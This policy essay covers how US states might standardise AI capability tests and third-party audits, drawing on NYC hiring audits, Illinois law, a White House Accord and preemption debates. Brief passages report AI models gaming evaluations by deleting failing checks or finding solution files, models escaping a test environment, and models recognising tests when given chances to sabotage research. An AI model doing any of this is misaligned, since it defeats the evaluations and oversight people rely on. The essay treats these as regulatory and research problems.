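Missing information caused more trouble. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race. Suppose the tool also screened 20 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 40 ÷ 120 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool moved them all forward, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. They thought that case unlikely, and the share was 28% if the missing applicants resembled the others.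 Some auditors did not use data from real applicants, and at least one used scores from a random number generator, which provide no information about the hiring tool.

The city's enforcement caught little of this. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed it in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It is also hard to say how many employers are breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that employers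 have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation.

A formula is therefore only part of a test method. The city would also have had to specify which applicants to count, how to treat missing answers and which groups to compare, much as the cigarette standard specifies the thickness of a metal ring.

### What a repeatable test would have to fix

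The relevant tests for the frontier laws are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that might contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into a power company's network. Two laboratories would have to agree on seven things to get the same result.

| What the method must fix | Why results differ without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | A provider may serve a compressed copy of the model, and its safeguards may be on or off |
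| Tasks | One laboratory's hacking tasks may be harder than another's |
| Elicitation | Better prompts and more computing time for reasoning usually raise scores |
| Tool access | A model that can run code or search the web can do more, and it may find the answers online |
| Number of attempts | More tries at each task make a success more likely |
| Scoring | A computer program, a human expert and a second AI model may grade one answer differently |
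| Pass limit | The same score may be lawful in one state and unlawful in the next |

A test result can depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model solves a certain task 20% of the time. If a laboratory gives it five attempts and requires one success, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the laboratory requires at least three successes, the chance is 6%. Both rules can be reasonable, because a hacker needs to succeed only once, while a hospital needs a system that works nearly every time. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every score depends on a theory of what it means to be capable, which evaluators usually leave unstated.

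Now suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 40 hacking tasks. Laboratory A uses one plain prompt and records 12 successes. Laboratory B spends two weeks improving the prompts, gives the model more tools and records 20. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% interval, a range calculated so that it will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With a success rate p on n tasks, and z = 1.96, one standard formula is:

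(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| | 40 tasks | 95% interval | 400 tasks at the same rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 12 successes (30%) | 18–45% | 120 successes | 26–35% |
| Laboratory B | 20 successes (50%) | 35–65% | 200 successes | 45–55% |

With 40 tasks the intervals overlap, so an official might attribute the gap to chance. With 400 tasks the intervals would be about a third as wide, but the two laboratories would still be 20 points apart because they tested the model differently. If a state set a limit of 40%, the larger test would leave Laboratory A confident that the model was under the limit and Laboratory B equally confident that it was over. The cigarette laboratories could calculate their sampling error and check it against one another's results because they all followed the same steps.

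Better statistics help only with sampling error. NIST researchers tried a statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The method estimates how hard each question is and measures uncertainty more efficiently, but an official still couldn't use it to work out what Laboratory A would have found with better prompts.

Laboratory B's result may also mislead if it tuned its prompts on the same 40 tasks it reported, because those prompts may work less well on other tasks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments including the United States, advises evaluators to divide the tasks into three sets. As a rule of thumb, two to five tasks are for first experiments, 70–80% are for tuning and the remaining 20–30% are for the reported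 result. With 40 tasks, that might mean two, 28 and 10. If the model solved five of the last 10, the interval would run from 24% to 76%, which is too wide for most legal purposes. A careful version of this test needs hundreds of tasks, which specialists have to write and check.

Requiring every laboratory to use identical prompts would remove much of the disagreement, but it might hide what some models can do. The same guidance recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way, but it does not extend this advice to prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. Testing every product in the same way is fair for cigarettes but less suitable for AI models, because a criminal would try other prompts if the standard one failed.

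### How much results vary in practice

Laboratory B's advantage of 20 points is realistic. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) gave five models the same 139 tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files, with three attempts at each. Starace meant to vary only the scaffold, the software that passes a model instructions, connects it to tools and decides when it has finished. Changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this.

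One of the three scaffolds also used a different browsing tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap. This hardly matters for a state, since the evaluator also chooses the tools. Starace also cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with light elicitation and 62% with heavy elicitation.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how scaffolds, the software built around a model, affect measures of safety such as whether the model gives biased answers or agrees with a user who is wrong. The main experiment had six models and 60,112 scored evaluations. On average, two of the three scaffolds changed the results by less than two points, and the third, which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. The effects differed widely between models. On the same questions about agreeing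 with users, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The form of the question often affected measured safety more than the scaffold did. In a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points on most of the benchmarks. Gringras scored the two forms differently, so the gap reflects the whole procedure, not only the wording. Using a simple keyword search instead of an AI judge to spot refusals would by itself have changed four of five findings and reversed some of them.

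Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the testing software and was one of the models tested, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work. Neither study tested weapons knowledge or hacking. Results on dangerous-capability tasks probably vary at least as much, because these tasks tend to be longer and more open-ended and leave more for the evaluator to decide.

Starace cites a comparison by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable. A ranking may therefore stay the same despite differences between laboratories, but a legal pass limit depends on the score itself.

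### Leaked, recognised and outdated tests

ASTM could publish every detail of the cigarette test without making it less reliable, because a cigarette could pass only by going out on filter paper. But a model trained on an AI test's questions and answers may score higher than it would on new questions. The International Network recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. It also warns that models sometimes search for the answers online, delete the checks they are failing or find solution files left in the test environment. Starace's 139 tasks came from a set whose answers are public, and a planned run on questions with withheld answers did not go ahead.

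In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme that hides its test data from models and their developers until the test. The programme supplies common data, measures and scoring, according to Defense One (2026). Its first tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the launch to growing demand for independent tests and to reports that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

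A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, investigated this by building a more realistic test environment and asking models to distinguish records of its runs from records of ordinary use. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But when the tasks gave models an opportunity to sabotage research, the models often answered afterwards that they had been in an evaluation. This is a problem for regulators, because the dangerous situations they care about are the ones that look most like tests. Checking whether a model mentions being tested isn't enough, because it may recognise the test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure that.

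Even a secret, realistic test can become too easy. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer distinguish the best models. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, came close to saturation in about a year. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 answered 39% correctly, and people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the subject answered 65%. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 87.7% on a harder subset of 198 questions, which both expert checkers had answered correctly and most non-experts had got wrong. New York's cigarette regulation, by contrast, still requires a 2002 edition of its test.

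If a state had set a limit at the experts' score of 65% in 2023, leading models would have exceeded it by the end of 2024. In one sense the limit would have worked, because it would have shown when models reached expert level. But the test could not then have shown which models were far beyond that level, or whether a new model was much more dangerous than the last. Saturation is therefore a bigger problem when a test is used to rank models, while differences in elicitation are a bigger problem when it is used to check them against a limit. A state that wanted one test for both purposes would need to control elicitation and keep replacing the tasks.

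### Texts that states could cite

Several bodies have written texts that a state could incorporate by reference. Most describe how an organisation should evaluate models, or manage its AI work in general, without specifying the test tasks or a passing result.

| Text | Status | Test method or management procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance from the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary; published as a draft in January 2026 | Procedure for choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests |
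| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Voluntary; launched in July 2026 | Test method, but starting with image tasks |
| ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | Voluntary; published in 2023 | Management procedure |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary for developers to sign | Management procedure, with quality criteria for evaluations |
| Guidance from the International Network | Voluntary; published in July 2026 | Procedure for running automated tests |
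| Developers' own safety frameworks | Required in California; New York follows in 2027 and Illinois in 2028 | Management procedure, different at each company |

CAISI, which is part of NIST, released its draft with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it acknowledged that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments until the end of March. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The International Network's July guidance builds on it and still refers to the draft.

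ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company organises its AI work, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. An auditor can certify a company under it without testing any model. International bodies have also published test methods for narrower kinds of AI. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) covers measuring how well a system sorts things into categories, which would suit a spam filter but not a model that might help somebody build a weapon.

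The EU code covers testing in more detail. Its signatories' evaluations must be reproducible and have both internal and external validity. Internal validity roughly means that the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test. These are good criteria for judging a test, but two developers could meet them with entirely different tasks and limits.

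Evaluators have agreed on more than developers have, and the International Network's guidance is the most detailed agreed text. But it covers only automated tests, mainly of what a model can do when answering questions. It omits tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much more it helps people than, say, an internet search does. It also leaves much of the advice on AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, to other documents. The omitted tests are the ones most needed under the state laws, given how those laws define catastrophic risk.

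Evaluators also share software, which may do as much as any guidance to make their tests consistent. Two laboratories that use the same version of a program make many of the same small choices. Starace ran every test in Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute, and used GAIA's official scoring code without changes. But Starace had to alter Inspect to give Google's model the same combination of tools as the others, so a standard would need to specify the software version and any changes to it.

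### Procedures before tests

In 1884, ASME's engineers published a standard method for running a boiler trial, thirty years before they agreed on what made a boiler safe.

States have practical reasons to follow the same order with AI. A common procedure would make disagreements easier to resolve even while laboratories used different tests, and good test records don't become outdated in a year. If Laboratories A and B had kept the records that the International Network recommends, an official could see which model version each had tested, every prompt and answer, the settings it had tried and discarded, and how it had scored the results. The official might then conclude that B's higher figure was the better guide to what a hacker could achieve.

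States could begin with disclosure, which wouldn't require any legislature to decide how much hacking ability is too much. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements, so it could require each assessment summary to cover the seven items in the table above. The version of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly already requires summaries in a machine-readable format, and its stated purpose is to make claims about models easier to verify. Readers in every state could see the summaries online.

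The weakness of this approach is that a developer can thoroughly document an easy test. New York City's hiring audits failed partly because the city specified what results to report but not enough about how to produce them. A common list of disclosures would expose a weak test, but someone would still have to read the disclosures and object.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to be wary of fixing AI tests early. It describes a lack of rigorous science behind AI evaluation, warns that early policy choices can shape a technology's path for a long time, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measures as well as adjust the thresholds. The sealed-beam headlamp illustrates the risk, since a rule that standardised a useful lamp then kept better designs off the road for years. A fixed AI test could also do harm if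 developers trained their models to pass it and the public took a pass as proof of safety. Gringras estimated how reliably a combined score from four safety benchmarks measures a model's overall safety, and the estimate ranged from nearly useless to very good. Such an uncertain score is a poor basis for deciding whether a company may release a model.

Waiting also has drawbacks. The committee that chose the national hose thread knew the thread was weaker than it might have been, but cities that adopted it were still better off than those that kept arguing. The longer each developer builds its own tests, the more expensive it becomes to switch, as New York City found with its stock of eight-thread fire equipment. A rough test with a low limit might still catch a model with obviously dangerous abilities.

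The exam for boiler inspectors is a better model for an AI test than cigarette testing is. California accepted a score of 75% on the National Board's exam without writing the questions, and an examiner can change the questions every year while keeping the subjects and the pass mark. States could do the same for AI by publishing the procedure, the subjects and the limit while keeping the current tasks secret. A developer might object, as Kansas theatre owners could about the electrical code, that it could not find out what the law required. Publishing old tasks would partly answer that objection, except where they would help somebody build a weapon.

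## Whose check of an AI system other states would accept

Even if every state adopted the same AI test, each would have to decide whose results to believe. Boiler officials solved this by accepting any inspector who had passed the National Board's examination. AI has no such inspectors, and in California and New York large developers check themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe California's SB 53 as a law under which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions but officials can verify their claims. They conclude that California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organisations that could do the verifying.

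### The audit that Illinois kept

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois all tried to make developers pay for an outside audit. California's legislators added the requirement to SB 53 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's rewrite of RAISE left it out. Both laws still require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk and summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. A developer that used none could presumably comply by saying so. Illinois kept the audit, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) calls a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law."

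The text published by the Illinois General Assembly requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and show competence, which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm with a few specialists on contract could probably qualify. Illinois has no licence or examination for these auditors, and no official approves the developer's choice.

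The audit covers compliance with one section of the act. The auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its framework, issued its transparency reports, sent the state its summaries of risks from internal use, and avoided misleading statements. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. Incident reporting falls under a different section, so the audit covers it only where the developer made commitments about handling incidents in its framework.

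The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The report also covers the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the two state offices ask for the report, the act gives them access "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public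 records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to receive some. But the act doesn't guarantee that it will, so Illinois officials may see no more of the report than the public does.

A developer that skips the audit faces the act's usual fines, but the act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and no deadline for the auditor to finish.

### The objections in Springfield

The audits were the most disputed part of the Illinois bill. According to the newspaper group CNHI, one complaint was that they broke with a plan for three states to follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. The complaint is accurate, but the added burden is modest, because Illinois's audit doesn't conflict with the California or New York laws and a developer can satisfy all three by doing the extra work once.

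John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, told a committee on 13 May 2026 that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". Legislators amended it the following week to set out who could audit and what the audit should include. Auditors would now have to show some experience with frontier safety specialists.

Even after the amendments, a representative of TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objected that the state would be requiring private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. How subjective they are depends largely on how precisely the developer writes its framework. If a company commits to run a named set of hacking tasks before each release and to add safeguards above a stated score, an auditor can check that from the records. If it promises only "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor has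 to decide what is appropriate or accept almost anything. Developers therefore have an incentive to be vague, since precise promises give an auditor more failures to find. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" counters that incentive, so it may make the Illinois audit work better.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's term for AI. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its wording on four layers of control:

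1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
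4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The Accord's wording about hacking follows a series of hacking incidents by the companies' own models. The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

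The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own, sign up an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical safety controls |
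| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls and, if possible, have independent directors meet to review how well it is complying |

Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will check. The standards are also internal, so the six companies' auditors may each use a different document. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

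### Who counts as an auditor

The Accord doesn't define a qualified auditor either. Similarly, some of the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023).

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could both meet the Accord's terms with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One developer might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a narrow scope that leaves out the main risks, and customers would see only a favourable report. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, defined criteria and independent review of the auditors' work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor asks for rules partly because they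 would protect careful firms from being undercut by careless ones.

Both articles come from people who sell audits. Schellman offers accredited AI assurance, and a rule requiring accreditation would bring it work. That doesn't make the argument wrong (boiler makers also stood to gain from the boiler code), and the gap is obvious from the Accord's own wording. But the financial interest is a reason to be careful about the remedy. A qualification built around accounting and cybersecurity audits could exclude small non-profit groups that know far more about testing models. Desai partly concedes this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each bring something the other lacks.

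Evaluators have proposed their own conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed in September 2026. The signatories asked every frontier company to let in several outside organisations that would keep full editorial control and disclose their methods, findings and access. They said an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier company, take payment that depends on its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the company it evaluates.

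That last condition is stricter than Illinois law. A consulting firm that audits a developer would fail the Forum's test if it also earned $50 million a year helping clients install that developer's models. Whether it would also fail in Illinois depends on whether that income is a "financial interest", which the act doesn't define.

Anthropic, a signatory of the Accord, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it rules out evaluators that hold equity in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*,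 questions whether the arrangement will produce meaningful oversight.

Deep access can also weaken independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But he also warned that auditors who have a badge and a desk at the company go to Friday drinks, make friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Boiler inspectors also spent their days in other people's factories, but many worked for insurers that would have to pay if a boiler exploded. Nobody who audits an AI model is in that position.

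The account an auditor uses can also affect how a model behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to work at AI companies. An auditor using an employee's account might therefore see slightly more cautious behavior than the public does.

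Examining the auditors could settle these disputes. In 2021 the researcher Deborah Raji proposed an oversight board that would certify AI auditors, set audit standards and supervise the work, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*. It would do for AI audits roughly what the National Board does for boiler inspections. Neither the Illinois act nor the Accord creates such a body.

### One audit for three rules

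A developer that sells in Illinois, has signed the Accord and follows the EU's code of practice will want to pay for one audit instead of three. Signatories to the EU code are expected to have independent outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

| | Illinois | White House Accord | EU code of practice |
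|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Did the developer follow its framework and publish what it had to? | Do the controls work as intended? | How dangerous is this model? |
| Evidence | Records and internal controls | The auditor's choice | Tests of the model |
| Access | "All materials reasonably necessary", perhaps only on the premises and without taking notes | Not specified | Adequate access to the model itself |
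| Confidentiality | Redacted report published | Report goes to the board committee | Report goes to the EU's AI Office, with at most a summary for the public |
| Liability | Fines for the developer | None | Fines for the developer under the EU's AI Act |

A developer might promise in its framework to test each new model on 40 hacking tasks and to add safeguards if the model solves half of them. Its staff use one plain prompt, the model solves 12, and the company releases it without the safeguards. The Illinois auditor reads the logs, sees that the staff ran the test and respected the limit, and reports substantial compliance. The Accord's auditor might look at the same logs and then notice that the software for detecting models breaking out of their test environment had been switched off for a week. An evaluator working under the EU code reruns the tasks with better prompts and tools, and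 the model solves 20. That result reaches the company's own limit, though the company has arguably kept its promise.

One team could make all three findings. Illinois law does not stop an auditor from doing more than the act requires, and a developer can hire the same firm for every purpose. As with the heaters, the broadest audit would cover the narrower ones. The problems arise in what happens to the findings afterward.

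Illinois calls for an audit once a year, while the EU code ties its evaluations to particular models, and a company may release several in that time. This difference in timing is a fairly small problem, because the Illinois auditor could reuse evaluations already done that year. Staffing is a harder problem. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team, and too few qualified people exist. A lead auditor trained in compliance would also have to sign off on hacking tests that only a specialist can judge.

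Confidentiality is a bigger problem. Illinois lets the developer stop the auditor from copying or removing materials, so the auditor may have little to show another government that asks how the company reached a figure. The published copy of the report will omit the details that matter most to an expert, such as the tasks and prompts. The developer could agree to share the full report with each government, but no law requires it to.

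Because of liability, a single audit report probably couldn't serve every audience. In Illinois, a developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, so the attorney general could use an auditor's record of a departure as evidence. Under the Accord, the same finding goes to a board committee and has no legal consequence. An auditor can tell a board bluntly that a control is useless, but company lawyers will fight over that sentence in a report the company has to publish. Most developers would probably end up with one body of evidence and a separate report for each audience, which would still be much cheaper than three audits.

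The equivalence clause in the Illinois act won't help, because a federal document counts only if it sets rules for reporting incidents and requires audits of that reporting. The Accord's four layers include neither. The clause is stricter than the act's own audit requirement, which barely covers incident reports. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asks the President to publish the administration's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which supports an executive order from June. A state can hardly decide whether such a framework is equivalent to its own rules while the framework stays confidential.

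If Ohio wanted audits, its legislature could take a shorter route and accept by law any audit that meets the Illinois act as it stands today. Naming the present text would avoid the problem that got the Kansas wiring law struck down, and the redacted reports would already be online. But Ohio would be relying on a firm that the developer had chosen and paid, and that no Illinois official had checked for competence.

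### How insurance regulators came to trust one another

Insurance regulators faced much the same problem and mostly solved it. In 1945, Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states, so a company that sells policies in thirty states answers to thirty departments. The states' chief insurance regulators belong to the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private body of state officials, like the National Board for boilers.

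In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. A bulletin explains how an agency will apply existing laws. This one states that decisions insurers make with AI, such as setting a price or refusing a claim, must comply with the same laws on unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices as any other decision. It says each insurer should keep a written programme for governing its AI, including systems bought from outside suppliers, and it lists the documents an examiner may request. Like the frontier laws, it sets no test method or performance threshold.

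About half the states had adopted the bulletin by the end of 2025. Adoption was quick partly because a commissioner can usually issue a bulletin without going to the legislature, and because the bulletin adds little to what existing law already implied. A few large states, including California, New York and Texas, rely on their own rules or guidance.

The NAIC's accreditation programme is older and much stronger. It began in 1989–90, after a series of insurance companies failed, and covers solvency, meaning whether an insurer has enough money to pay its claims. Every five years, outside reviewers visit each state's insurance department to check that the state has laws substantially similar to the NAIC's standards and that its staff examine insurers competently. All fifty states are now accredited.

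States work to keep their accreditation because losing it could hurt their insurers. Normally the state where an insurer has its legal home examines its finances, and other states accept the report. Under the NAIC's model law on examinations, a state should accept such a report only if the home state's department was accredited or accredited examiners took part. A legislature that lets its laws fall below the accreditation standards therefore exposes its local insurers to repeated examinations by other states, which gives those insurers reason to complain. No federal law requires states to do any of this.

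The AI bulletin gets none of that support, because accreditation covers solvency and a state can ignore the bulletin without losing its accreditation. The NAIC has tried to make AI examinations more alike through a shared evaluation tool, which a dozen states agreed to pilot in 2026. State examiners use its questionnaires to ask insurers how much they use AI, how they govern that use, which systems carry high risks and what data those systems rely on. The tool could give several states the same record of an insurer's AI, but it doesn't measure how any model behaves.

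Frontier AI regulators could copy the accreditation programme's main idea, which is to check the examiners themselves. An accredited department or auditor would examine a developer once, and the other states would accept the report. This would be harder than in insurance, because a state can threaten an insurer's licence if it refuses to show an examiner its books, while a frontier developer needs no such licence from any state.

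The other difficulty is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a home-state system would make California the examiner of most of the industry. New York and Illinois would have few examinations to offer in return. Insurers, by contrast, are based all over the country, so each state examines some companies and depends on other states for the rest, and all of them lose if the system breaks down.

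## Federal AI rules and the dispute over overriding state law

Under a federal audit rule, Ohio would not have to decide whether to trust an audit done for Illinois, because every developer would have to submit the same audit to the same regulator. Congress took much the same approach to car safety in 1966. But the first federal AI proposals would have stopped states from regulating AI and would not have set any federal safety rule. Most of the argument since has been about what states should get in exchange for giving up that power.

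### The moratorium and the litigation task force

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The moratorium would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing", according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. A similar law for heaters would have cancelled State A's limit of 90 °C and left no limit. California, New York and Illinois had no frontier AI laws in force when the Senate voted, so under the moratorium they would probably not have had any until 2035.

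The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attached conditions to federal funding. A president can't repeal a state statute, and the order set no safety rule that a state law could conflict with. So the task force must base its lawsuits on the Constitution or on statutes that Congress passed for other reasons.

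In the same month, broad bills on children's online safety also divided the parties in Congress over whether to override state law, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its own recommendations for AI legislation, a National Policy Framework that Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* describes as having seven pillars.

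### What a lawsuit against a state AI law can argue

A challenger has three main arguments, and their strength depends on what kind of duty the state has imposed.

One argument for overriding a state law is that it conflicts with federal law. This is hard to show for state frontier AI laws because Congress has not passed one of its own. A developer can take part in a voluntary federal review and also publish the framework that California requires. A challenger would have to argue that Congress meant to leave developers unregulated. The First Circuit rejected a similar argument about Chrysler's extra headlamp, refusing to create a "no man's land" in which neither the federal government nor the states could act.

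The second argument is that the law unduly burdens interstate commerce. This claim also looks weak after the California pork case, because the frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike and one published document can satisfy all three. It would be much stronger if one state required developers to train on certain data and another prohibited it, because a developer could then show, as the truckers did with their mudguards, that no single product was lawful in both states.

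The third is compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, and the frontier laws mostly require companies to publish information. A state can reply that a release date or a test result is a plain fact about a product, like the "FSC" mark on a cigarette pack. Whether the framework counts as plain fact is more debatable, because it has to describe how the company judges catastrophic risk. But the company decides what its opinion is, and the state requires only that it publish that opinion and act on it. A duty to run a test regulates what a company does more than what it says, so the California and New York laws may be more exposed to a speech claim because they do not require outside evaluation.

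### The June 2026 draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it contained safety rules. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish frameworks similar to those the states require, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft would also have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

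The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) sorts state laws into groups:

| State law | Treatment under the draft | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|
| The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | "Federalize" | Published frameworks, incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection nationwide |
| California's AB 2013, on publishing summaries of training data | Preempt | Transparency duties for frontier companies only |
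| Part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated images, audio and video | Preempt | Voluntary standards from NIST |
| Laws on the use or deployment of AI, general laws such as civil rights, and product liability claims | Keep | None |

Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) likewise concludes that the wording could preempt all three frontier laws. The difference would matter a lot to a state legislature. Under the federal text, California's attorney general could still have sued developers, but California's legislators could not have improved that text if it proved too weak.

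The draft would have replaced the frontier laws' binding duties with other binding duties, but it would have replaced California's requirement to mark AI-generated media with voluntary standards.

The line between developing a model and deploying it would also have been hard to apply. New York's rule that companion chatbots remind users they are talking to a machine concerns use, so it would have remained in force. A state ban on training models with certain biological data concerns development, so it would have been overridden. A law requiring developers to test a model for hacking ability before offering it to residents would be harder to classify, because the testing happens during development but the duty arises only if the company wants to deploy the model. Judges could disagree about such a law, as they disagreed about which "aspect of performance" Chrysler's headlamp involved.

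The bipartisan draft drew opposition from members of both parties. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to any attempt to limit states' power to protect workers, MeriTalk reported. Representative Chip Roy, a Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reported opposition within the industry. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but that its preemption was so broad that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

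### Copying the states, then overriding them

OpenAI has proposed a similar sequence, which it calls "reverse federalism". Congress would write the main duties from the state frontier laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding to them. This resembles what happened with cars, when federal officials adopted SAE's standards and headlamp rules that states were already using.

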